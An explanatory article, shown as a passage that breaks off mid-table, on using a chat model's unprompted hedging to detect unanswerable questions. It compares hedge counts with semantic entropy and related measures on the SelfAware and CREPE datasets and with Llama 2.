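# In-dialogue uncertainty: using a chat model's hedging to detect unanswerable questions

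## Unanswerable questions, hedging and abstention

In-dialogue uncertainty is the doubt that a chat model, such as ChatGPT, expresses unprompted in its reply, through phrases such as "perhaps", "I think" or "it is unclear". Researchers have proposed it as an easily obtained sign that a question has no answer. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues introduced the term in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024). LLMs, or large language models, are the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants. The paper gives "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" as an example of an unanswerable question. Einstein died in 1955 and Apple sold its first iPhone in 2007, so no color is correct.

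Asked which color of iPhone Einstein preferred, a model could reply that he preferred black. This is a hallucination, a made-up answer presented as fact, and a reader who does not know the dates cannot spot it. The model could also reply that Einstein might perhaps have liked a plain black one. The color is still invented, but "might" and "perhaps" are hedges, words or phrases that weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim, and they give the reader some warning. Or the model could point out that Einstein died half a century before the iPhone existed and so had no preference.

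The correction is the best of these replies, but it contains no hedges. Tomani and colleagues measured in-dialogue uncertainty by counting hedge words, so the correction scores zero, the same as the reply that flatly invents an answer. Hedging can reveal an unanswerable question only when the model responds to the question with doubt. Experiments are needed to show how often models do that, and for which questions.

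### Kinds of unanswerable question

An unanswerable question has no determinate correct answer, no matter who tries to answer it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts such questions into five categories. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses six, as does *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline to answer when they should. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) uses four: futuristic, incomplete, incorrect and ambiguous. These schemes mostly describe similar questions under different labels, and five kinds cover most of them.

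| Kind | Example | Source of the example | A helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" | Tomani and colleagues | Corrects the assumption |
| Unknown to anyone | "Is there a physics theory that can explain everything?" | Amayuelas and colleagues | Explains that the matter is open |
| Subjective | "How do you describe happiness?" | Amayuelas and colleagues | Sets out several views |
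| Underspecified | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | Kirichenko and colleagues | Asks for the dog's weight |
| About the future | "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" | Amayuelas and colleagues | Explains why nobody can know yet |

The categories of unanswerable questions are not sharply defined. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish underspecified questions, such as the one about the dog, which more detail would make answerable, from unknown ones, which no amount of detail would settle because nobody has the answer. Amayuelas and colleagues keep a separate category for counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence. But their example of a false assumption, about who would host the Olympics "if Detroit hadn't been elected", is also a counterfactual. *AbstentionBench* also includes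 "stale" questions, about events after the model's training data ends. Someone with current news can answer these, so they are not strictly unanswerable.

Questions with false presuppositions are a difficult case because they are arguably answerable. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model can answer such a question by stating the presupposition and correcting it. It follows Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), which held that the adequate reply is the negated presupposition, a "corrective indirect response". The iPhone question has no direct answer, since no color would be correct, but a model that knows the dates can correct the presupposition with full confidence. Nobody can be that confident about which stock will do best in ten years. Hedges should therefore be a better sign of questions about the future, or of open scientific problems, than of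 false presuppositions.

### Why a wrong answer is a different failure

The question "In which year did Einstein move to Princeton?" has an answer, 1933, so a model that writes 1935 has answered an answerable question wrongly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) treats this as a separate failure from answering a question that the model should not have answered at all.

The remedies differ as well. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, distinguish "data uncertainty", where the question is ambiguous or lacks information, from "model uncertainty", where a unique answer exists but the model cannot work it out unaided. In the latter case the model should use a tool such as a search engine, which can find the date of the move to Princeton. A search engine cannot find the color of Einstein's phone or the dog's weight, so the useful next step there is to correct the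 user or ask for the missing fact.

The reply "I don't know" honestly reports a gap in the model's knowledge when the question is about Princeton, but it is slightly misleading when the question is about the iPhone, because it leaves the user believing that there is a color to know.

The distinction also affects how researchers build tests. An unanswerable question is unanswerable for every model, so annotators can label it once and reuse the label for years. Whether a model will get an answerable question wrong depends on the model, so Ren and colleagues label these questions only after a given model fails on them.

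### Abstention, and what counts as one

Abstention means withholding a direct answer by declining, saying the answer is unknown, asking for clarification or disputing the question. The correction about Einstein's dates is therefore an abstention, but the hedged guess is not, because it still offers a color.

Definitions of abstention vary. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from directly answering, including those that do so by "communicating uncertainty or caveats". Wen, Yao and colleagues, in their survey *Know Your Limits* (2025), score refusal from 0, where the user gets the answer, to 1, where the model abstains fully. In between they place replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which they call partial abstention. They note that some systems use a threshold to turn partial abstention into a plain yes or no. A filter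 that counts hedges does this too, using the count to decide whether the user sees a partial answer.

Any such filter will sometimes cause a false refusal, which is an abstention on a question the model could have answered. False refusals are easy to overlook when the discussion focuses only on hallucination. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A fair evaluation of an abstention method therefore measures how many invented answers it stops for each good answer it withholds.

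How a model expresses doubt depends heavily on its training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. People judge the model's replies, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Before this stage, the "base" model only continues text, so researchers often compare the base and RLHF versions of a model to see how RLHF changed its hedging.

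### Declining below a threshold

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is much older than chat models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best possible rule for a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes) that may also reject an input. For example, a machine that reads handwritten digits may be given a smudge that could be a 3 or an 8. If forced to choose, it will often be wrong, so it may be better to pass the smudge to a clerk.

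*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) states Chow's rule, which rejects an input if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. That probability is the classifier's chance of being right, so the rule rejects the inputs on which the classifier is most likely to err.

The right threshold depends on the penalties for errors and rejections, as Hellman and Raviv (1970) noted in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and some smaller amount *c* for a rejection. If the classifier is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for answering and *c* for rejecting, so answering is better when *p* > 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case *c* = 0.2, where the classifier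 should answer only if it is more than 80 percent sure. Whether it is 88 or 96 percent sure makes no difference to the decision. A crude measure like a hedge count therefore need not track confidence finely, as long as it puts most questions on the correct side of the threshold.

Fumera and colleagues point out that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. They add that a stricter threshold rejects some correct classifications along with the errors. In a chat model, rejecting a correct answer is a false refusal.

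A deeper mismatch is that Chow's digit reader treats the smudge as some digit and is uncertain only about which one. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a classifier to reject an input: the model does not capture the true relation between inputs and outputs in that region, or the input is too unlike the training data. Neither reason quite fits a fluent, ordinary-looking question to which every possible answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that a language model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable at all.

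Tomani and colleagues kept Chow's threshold but changed the score, testing the number of hedges in the reply as well as measures of entropy, which capture how widely a model's possible answers spread. Hendrickx and colleagues would call a hedge filter a "dependent rejector", which examines the predictor's output before deciding whether to reject. Developers can add such a rejector to an existing model without retraining it, but the rejector can be no better than the score it relies on.

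### Scoring a detector with AUROC

Researchers usually compare scores using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case, here an unanswerable question, above a random negative case, here an answerable one.

Suppose that a model answers four questions. Its replies to the two unanswerable ones contain 5 hedges and 1 hedge, and its replies to the two answerable ones contain 0 and 2. Each unanswerable question forms a pair with each answerable one, which makes four pairs:

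- 5 against 0: the unanswerable question has more hedges, so the ranking is correct.
- 5 against 2: correct.
- 1 against 0: correct.
- 1 against 2: wrong.

Three of the four pairs are correct, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect score would reach 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

The "area" in the name is the area under a curve that plots the share of unanswerable questions caught against the share of answerable ones wrongly flagged, as the threshold changes. In this example, a filter that flags every reply with at least 5 hedges catches one of the two unanswerable questions and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 2 adds a false alarm and catches nothing new. Lowering it to 1 catches both unanswerable questions, still with one false alarm. The area under the resulting curve is again 0.75. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves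 that the area and the pairwise chance are equal when the scores are continuous.

Hedge counts are small whole numbers, so ties are common, and a tied pair earns half credit. With *u* for the hedge count of a random unanswerable question and *a* for that of a random answerable one, the full definition, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) sets out for scores in general, is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u > a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u = a).$$

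If the second answerable reply had contained 1 hedge instead of 2, the last pair would have been a tie and AUROC would have risen to 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) remarks that people often ignore the tie term because ties are rare. The term has to be included for hedge counts, because if most replies contain no hedges, most pairs are ties, and these move AUROC towards 0.5.

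AUROC here measures how well hedging separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, not the quality of the replies. If a model is asked about the color of Einstein's phone, inventing a color and adding three hedges raises the AUROC, while correcting the user without hedging lowers it.

### Two test sets: SelfAware and CREPE

Two collections of questions recur in research on this subject, and they differ in ways that matter for hedging.

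Yin and colleagues built SelfAware from 2,858 candidate questions gathered from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts with access to search engines judged each candidate independently, and the team kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. They then sorted a random 100 of these by hand according to why they had no answer. Of the 100, 27 percent were completely subjective, such as whether one would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea. Another 25 percent lacked scientific consensus, 23 percent were philosophical, and 15 percent required imagining the future, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. The last 10 percent had "too many variables", such as a sum in which John has 24 dollars and spends "3 or 5" of them a week.

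None of SelfAware's five categories is for false presuppositions. A few of its questions do contain one ("How come god was born from nothingness?"), but the iPhone question doesn't fit naturally into the dataset. Tomani and colleagues tested hedge counting on this set, so their result applies mainly to questions of taste, speculation and open debate, and much less to questions like their own example.

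Yin and colleagues took SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions from three existing sets of factual questions: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. They used SimCSE, which measures how close two sentences are in meaning, to pick the questions most similar to the unanswerable ones. Wikipedia contains the answers, and the team reasoned that models trained on Wikipedia plausibly know them. But GPT-4, the strongest model in their study, got only about 43 percent right. A model would therefore be right to hedge on many of the answerable questions, yet each such hedge counts as a false alarm when hedging is used to detect unanswerable ones.

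Yu and colleagues built CREPE from questions posted on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and paired each question with its most upvoted comment. Annotators discarded questions that were subjective or relied on personal experience. For the rest, they judged whether the comment exposed a false presupposition and, if it did, wrote down the presupposition and a correction. Two annotators worked on each question, and a third broke ties. Of the 8,466 labelled questions, 2,202 (26 percent) contain a false presupposition. For example, one user asked how anything can ever move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, mistakenly assuming that both forces act on the same object.

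These labels are less reliable than SelfAware's. They depend on the top comment being right, and Yu and colleagues concede that people can disagree about whether a question presupposes a given thing. Another study of the same forum found false presuppositions in only 10 percent of questions, and they attribute the lower figure to its leaving out partial rejections. In a sample of 50 questions with false presuppositions, 68 percent of the comments flagged the error with a recognizable cue, and 70 percent of those cues were negations, as in "It's not being stored at all" to someone who had asked how power plants store current. A chat model that denied false presuppositions outright, as these commenters often did, would produce few hedges to count.

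*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) objects that recognizing SelfAware's unanswerable questions takes reading comprehension, not self-knowledge, because it is enough to notice that a question is philosophical or a matter of taste. This matters little for using hedges as a filter, since a filter can work by any means, but it does make SelfAware an easy test. Wagner trained a simple classifier, with no language model involved, that saw only which words each question contained, and it separated SelfAware's two classes with an AUROC of 0.87. On CREPE, where both classes come from the same forum, the same method scored 0.59. The comparison with a hedge count is not quite even, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and a hedge count does not. Still, a hedge count that scores below 0.87 on SelfAware does worse than a simple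 word-based classifier that never sees the model's reply.

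## Two measures of uncertainty: hedge words and sampled answers

Tomani and colleagues counted hedges using a word list from *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text* (Islam, Xiao and Mercer, 2020). Islam and colleagues wanted to find moments of tension in interviews with survivors of the Rwandan genocide, where a hedged reply can mean that the survivor would rather not pursue a question.

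Their list of 76 hedges includes verbs such as "suppose" and "think", adverbs such as "arguably" and "seemingly", adjectives such as "unsure" and "unclear", and words such as "might" and "maybe". It also includes words that make a claim approximate, such as "generally" and "usually", and a few longer phrases such as "in my view".

### Counting the hedges in two replies

Other researchers have made different lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used a short one to measure how tentatively chat models explain their verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas. *Who Flips* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) used a broader one in a study of whether models abandon correct answers when someone argues against them. The table applies all three lists to two invented replies, one about the best stock of the next ten years and one about Einstein's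 iPhone.

| Reply | Islam and colleagues | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Nikeghbal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is unclear which stock will do best over the next ten years. I think a technology company might lead, but nobody knows." | 3 (unclear, think, might) | 2 (unclear, might) | 3 (unclear, might, but) |
| "Einstein had no preference. He died in 1955, but Apple did not sell an iPhone until 2007." | 0 | 0 | 1 (but) |

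The stock reply scores as more hedged than the correction about Einstein on all three lists. The correction scores 0 or 1, and the single point comes from a "but" that expresses no doubt. The stock reply's plainest statement of ignorance, "nobody knows", adds nothing to its score on any list.

### What a word count gets wrong

The lists differ most on words that connect statements. Nikeghbal and colleagues count "however", "although", "while", "but" and "yet" as hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva leave out "however", "although" and "while" because these words organize a text without showing how sure the writer is. Islam and colleagues put "however" on a separate list of discourse markers, which their full method uses alongside the 76 hedges.

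Counting "however" as a hedge word could change how well hedging appears to detect unanswerable questions. A good reply to a question of taste sets out several views, and "however" is a natural way to move between them. The count might therefore separate SelfAware's subjective questions from its factual ones, but it would be measuring how balanced the replies are rather than how uncertain the model is.

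Hedge counts also depend on how the program matches words. Nikeghbal and colleagues search for their hedges even inside longer words, so "but" matches "attribute" and "though" matches "thought". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva match only whole words, which avoids these false matches.

Many hedges are ambiguous even as whole words. For example, "think" is a hedge in "I think it's difficult" but not in "think about your children". Islam and colleagues wrote grammatical rules to separate such cases and tested their method on 3,000 interview sentences that three researchers had labelled independently. At least two of the three judged the sentence hedged in 247 cases. The method found 88.3 percent of these, but only 32.1 percent of the sentences it flagged were among the 247. These rates imply that it flagged about 680 sentences, about 460 of them false alarms.

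Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what a hedge is. Of the 604 sentences that at least one of the three researchers marked as hedged, 357 were marked by only one. When Islam and colleagues counted a sentence as hedged if any one researcher had marked it, 57.6 percent of the flagged sentences were correct. Tomani and colleagues describe only a count of words from the list, with no grammatical rules, so their measure probably produces even more false matches. They say they wanted only to see whether models hedge unprompted, not to build a perfect measure of hedging. Scattered false matches would mostly add noise, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5.

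Negation can make a word list miss hedges or count words that aren't hedging. "Unsure" is on the list of 76, but "not sure" expresses the same doubt and contains no listed word. Islam and colleagues handle this with a list of boosters, words that strengthen a claim, and treat a booster after "not" or "without" as a hedge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead ignore any listed word that has a negation among the three words before it. Their rule misses negations that come after the listed word, so "Einstein could not have owned an iPhone" scores one hedge for "could", although it is a flat denial. With "couldn't" in place of "could not", the sentence scores zero.

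A hedge count can include hedges that the reply only quotes. If a user asks which color Einstein might have liked, and the reply repeats the question before correcting it, the count includes the user's "might". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not remove quoted text, because they found little of it in their data.

Longer replies also have more room for hedges. The stock reply above has 23 words and, by the list of 76, 3 hedges, which is 13 per 100 words. If the model added 77 words of plain background about the stock market, the count would stay at 3 but the rate would fall to 3 per 100. Tomani and colleagues use the raw count. van Nuenen and Sachdeva use a rate, and also give credit for boosters such as "clearly" and "certainly":

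$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100.$$

A negative score means that hedges outnumber boosters. Texts of fewer than 20 words are not scored because the rate is unstable for them, so the 17-word correction about Einstein would be excluded.

Finally, people hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers hedge to be polite, particularly to someone of higher status, and to avoid blame if they are wrong. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is often sure that you did. Chat models learn from human writing, so their hedges may serve the same purposes. A politely worded correction of the iPhone question could then get a higher uncertainty score than a blunt one, even if the model were equally confident in both.

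Hedges also vary in strength, but a count would add one for each, whether the word is "possible", "unlikely" or "usually". In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of about 42 percent.

### Scoring hedging without a fixed list

People can avoid many of these errors by reading each reply and rating how doubtful it sounds, for example from 1 for a flat assertion to 5 for complete doubt. They understand negation and quotation and can tell a weak hedge from a strong one. But rating thousands of replies is expensive, and the disagreement among the three researchers who labelled the interviews suggests that any single rater's scores would be unreliable.

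A second language model can do the rating more cheaply. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the doubt in a reply by its effect on a listener. For a claim *P*, a reply *U* and a context *C*, such as the question,

$$\text{verbal uncertainty} = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C),$$

where the probability is the one that a listener would give to *P* after hearing the reply. Their example is a question about the 29th largest city in England. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener less convinced than "Bournemouth", so its verbal uncertainty is higher. In practice, a judge model reads each reply and assigns the score directly. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that such scores agree closely with people's impressions of how assertive a text is.

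This definition works well for a hedged answer, but it is ambiguous when the reply corrects the question. For example, the reply that Einstein died before the iPhone existed has a verbal uncertainty close to 1 if *P* is the claim that he preferred a black iPhone, because it convinces the listener that *P* is false. The score is close to 0 if *P* is the correction itself. A judge model may therefore flag corrections that a hedge count misses, depending on how its instructions define the claim.

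Another option is to fit the dictionary to the texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but dropped them after reading 200 uses in their models' explanations. None was a hedge, and about two-thirds were direct judgments, as in "Your reaction is reasonable". The researchers warn that their choices may not suit other subjects.

The same approach can produce a separate dictionary for each model from the phrases that the model habitually uses to express doubt. Such a dictionary could include "nobody knows" or "it's hard to say", which the general lists miss. But scores for different models would no longer be directly comparable, because each would be based on a different set of phrases.

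### Uncertainty in the probabilities of words

Measures of statistical uncertainty use the probabilities that the model assigned to the words in its reply, not their meaning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole reply.

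The simplest measure is the negative log-likelihood. For a reply of *L* tokens, Tomani and colleagues add up the logarithms of the token probabilities and reverse the sign:

$$\text{NLL} = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_L),$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the first token given the question, and each later probability also takes into account the tokens already written. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its negative log-likelihood is 1.02. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. A higher value means a less probable reply.

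Length distorts this measure too, since every token adds to the sum unless its probability is exactly 1. A reply of 100 near-certain tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, scores 2.02 nats, about twice the score of the three-token reply.

Predictive entropy measures how widely the model's possible replies spread. Nobody can list every possible reply, so researchers have the model answer the same question *N* times and average the negative log-likelihoods:

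$$\text{PE} \approx \frac{\text{NLL}_1 + \text{NLL}_2 + \dots + \text{NLL}_N}{N}.$$

Probable replies turn up more often in the sample, so a plain average gives them the right weight.

Predictive entropy mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out. Suppose a model is sure that Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933 but has five equally likely ways of putting it. Each wording has a probability of 0.2, so predictive entropy is log 5, or 1.61 nats, even though the model would give the same year every time.

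### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, removed the effect of phrasing by computing entropy over meanings. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Group the replies that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and compute the entropy of the totals.

The grouping step relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A separate model, often DeBERTa, checks each pair of replies in both directions, and two replies share a group only if each entails the other. "He moved in October 1933" entails "He moved in 1933", but the second doesn't entail the first, so under this strict rule they belong in different groups.

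Grouping replies by two-way entailment is imperfect. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared it with a person's grouping of the same replies on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, whether a large language model or a smaller specialized model judged entailment.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out the calculation in full. They first rescale the probabilities of the sampled replies so that they add up to 1, then sum them within each group to get a share $p(C_k)$ for group *k*. With *K* groups, semantic entropy is

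$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k) \log p(C_k).$$

Tomani and colleagues print a different formula. In the same notation, it averages the logarithms over the *K* groups, giving every group equal weight:

$$\text{SE} \approx -\frac{\log p(C_1) + \log p(C_2) + \dots + \log p(C_K)}{K}.$$

The difference between the formulas can reverse which of two sets of replies ranks as more uncertain. If ten replies split evenly between two meanings, both formulas give 0.69 nats. If they split nine to one, the model is more consistent, and the standard formula gives a lower value, 0.33. But the equal-weight formula gives a higher one, 1.20, because the one odd reply counts as much as the other nine together. Semantic entropy in the 2024 study may therefore perform better or worse than the standard version.

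### Ten samples from one model

Suppose that a model answers the iPhone question ten times. Four replies name black, three white, two silver and one gold. If each reply counts equally, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the standard formula gives

$$-(0.4\log 0.4 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 1.28 \text{ nats}.$$

The score ranges from 0, when all ten replies mean the same thing, to log 10, or 2.30, when no two do. A score of 1.28 (1.51 with the equal-weight formula) is a useful warning here, because the color the model makes up changes from one reply to the next.

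The table compares this case with four others in which all ten replies agree. Hedges are those on the list of 76.

| Ten replies | Semantic entropy | Hedges in each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Four different iPhone colors, split 4/3/2/1, stated flatly | 1.28 | 0 |
| "Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933" every time | 0 | 0 |
| "Einstein preferred black" every time | 0 | 0 |
| "It is unclear which stock will do best, and any forecast might be wrong" every time | 0 | 2 |
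| "Einstein died before the iPhone existed" every time | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy flags only the varying colors. A hedge count flags only the reply about stocks, and it would miss that too if the model wrote "Nobody can know which stock will do best", which has a count of 0. Neither measure can distinguish the repeated invention from the correct date and the correction of the false presupposition, although the user should trust only the latter two.

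Semantic entropy is known to be weak at detecting invented answers that the model repeats. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed the method at "confabulations", meaning arbitrary wrong answers, which they described as only a subset of hallucinations. An error that the model repeats every time falls outside that subset.

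Ma and colleagues found that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers to a question agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. Semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the sampled answers agree, so it gives the right and wrong answers in this group the same score, and its AUROC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5.

They proposed an alternative called semantic energy, which uses the raw scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. On these same questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two sets of factual questions. The raw scores therefore carry some information that the spread of answers lacks, but not much. Their questions all had answers, so the experiment does not show whether semantic energy would detect an unanswerable question, such as one about an invented iPhone color.

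Counting hedges also misses answers that a model makes up and states confidently. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time but hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses, so a filter based on hedges would have let most of its wrong answers through.

The two kinds of measure differ most when a model consistently refuses to answer. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that when the model declined every time, semantic entropy was low but verbal uncertainty was high. They regard the low entropy as a side effect of how semantic entropy works, since the model has recognized that it does not know the answer and has responded appropriately.

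This may partly explain why the two measures agree more on some datasets than on others. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model that Ji and colleagues tested, the correlation between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty was 0.59 on TriviaQA, where the model refused 5 percent of questions, 0.38 on NQ-Open, where it refused 9 percent, and 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43 percent. A refusal that the model repeats every time combines high expressed doubt with low entropy, so many such refusals should weaken the correlation. The datasets also differ in other ways, so refusals may not be the only cause.

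A model may also decline to answer in half of its replies and invent an answer in the rest. If all the invented answers agree, semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, so the measure does reflect inconsistency about whether to answer. A hedge count from a single reply would depend on which kind of reply the model gave.

### How sampling and grouping affect the result

A semantic entropy of 0 means only that the sampled replies agreed. If each reply has a 5 percent chance of giving a different answer, ten sampled replies will still all agree about 60 percent of the time.

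Semantic entropy also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated replies are normally identical and semantic entropy is 0 for every question. Ji and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 to get the model's main answer and 1.0 to get varied samples. Entropy values from studies that used different temperatures are not directly comparable.

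Long replies make the grouping harder. A model asked ten times for a theory that explains everything might answer each time that physicists have not found one, but discuss string theory in some replies and the history of physics in others. Strict two-way entailment would put many of these replies in separate groups, because each includes claims that the others don't imply. Semantic entropy would be high even though the model gave the same basic answer every time.

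An answerable question that invites a long explanation would produce the same spread. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to short replies or to replies that the grouping model has reduced to their main claim.

### Cost and access

| Measure | Replies per question | What it needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge count | One | A word list |
| Judge score | One or more | A second language model |
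| Negative log-likelihood | One | Token probabilities |
| Predictive entropy | Several | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Several | A grouping model, and usually token probabilities |

Counting hedge words takes by far the least computation of the measures, adding almost none to that needed to generate the reply. It requires only the reply's text, so it works even for users of commercial models whose developers do not reveal token probabilities. A developer can also apply it before the user sees the answer.

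To compute semantic entropy from ten samples, the model has to write ten replies, which takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. The grouping model then has to compare them. If it checks each new reply in both directions against one member of every existing group, it makes 18 judgments when all ten replies agree and 90 when they all differ. Tomani and colleagues advertise abstention with "almost no additional computational overhead", which is true of hedge counts and negative log-likelihood but not of the two entropies.

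Researchers can compute entropy without token probabilities by using the share of replies in each group, as in the ten-sample example. van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this for GPT-4.1 and three other models, sampling 15 verdicts on each dilemma. The models chose from five fixed verdicts, so the researchers didn't need a grouping model, as they would have for open-ended replies.

### What the definitions predict

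Semantic entropy should be better than hedge counts at catching wrong answers to answerable questions if the model's guesses vary. A model that does not know when Einstein moved to Princeton may name different years when sampled repeatedly, each without a hedge.

That same behavior makes semantic entropy a poor detector of unanswerable questions. Even GPT-4 got most of SelfAware's answerable questions wrong, so a weaker model would probably guess at many of them, and varied guesses would raise semantic entropy for those questions. If the model also answered the unanswerable questions with short, consistent replies that the matter is unknown, their semantic entropy would be low. The AUROC of semantic entropy could then fall close to 0.5 or below it.

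Hedge counts should detect unanswerable questions better on SelfAware, which includes questions about taste and unresolved debates, than on CREPE, where the right reply is often a correction without hedging.

Even if hedge counts identify the unanswerable questions in SelfAware well, reply length could explain part of the result. A model can answer a factual question in a few words but may write several paragraphs about the meaning of life, and longer replies contain more hedges even if the model is no more uncertain. Comparing the raw count with the rate per 100 words would show how much of the result comes from length.

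## The 2024 comparison on Llama 2

In April 2024, Tomani and colleagues at Meta and the Technical University of Munich published a study of which sign of doubt should make a chat model abstain. They compared a hedge count with three statistical measures: negative log-likelihood, predictive entropy and semantic entropy. They did not ask the models to state their confidence, because people don't normally ask for that in conversation.

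They tested Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta whose token probabilities they could access. The models have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each size has a base version and an RLHF version. These models are several generations old, and current chat models may hedge differently.

The unanswerable questions came from SelfAware, a dataset created by Yin and colleagues, who had already looked for doubt in the wording of replies. They compared pieces of each reply with reference sentences that express uncertainty, and flagged the reply if any piece was similar enough. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions flagged with the share of flags that were right. GPT-4 scored 75 percent on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 85 percent. Tomani and colleagues simply counted hedging words instead,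 and added the statistical measures, which Yin's team had not tried.

### Answerable against unanswerable questions

The main test measured how well each score ranked SelfAware's unanswerable questions above its answerable ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Measure | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge count | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.64 | 0.59 |
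| Negative log-likelihood | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Hedging performed best in both versions. It led the best statistical measure by 0.05 in the base model and 0.15 in the RLHF model. The lead grew partly because hedging improved and partly because predictive entropy got worse. The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the team used all 3,369 questions in SelfAware, the sampling error of the 0.75 is about 0.01 by a standard formula.

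The RLHF model's replies contained an average of 4.79 hedges (standard deviation 4.45) when the question was unanswerable and 1.67 (standard deviation 2.3) when it was answerable. Many replies to answerable questions contained no hedges, while replies to unanswerable ones usually contained at least one. The two groups still overlap heavily because the counts vary so widely within each.

These figures allow a rough check on the AUROC. If both sets of counts followed normal curves, then

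$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4.79 - 1.67}{\sqrt{4.45^2 + 2.3^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.62) \approx 0.73,$$

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The result is close to the reported 0.75. Hedge counts do not really follow normal curves, since a normal curve with a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 2.3 would put 23 percent of replies below zero hedges. But the check does show that the reported counts and the reported AUROC are consistent with each other.

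### Wrongly answered against unanswerable questions

A high hedge count might only mean that a question is hard. Llama 2 probably got many of SelfAware's answerable questions wrong, and a model that hedges on hard questions would hedge on those as well as on the unanswerable ones. Tomani and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, comparing the unanswerable questions with only those answerable questions that the model had answered wrongly.

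| Measure | AUROC, base | AUROC, RLHF | Mean for wrongly answered (RLHF) | Mean for unanswerable (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
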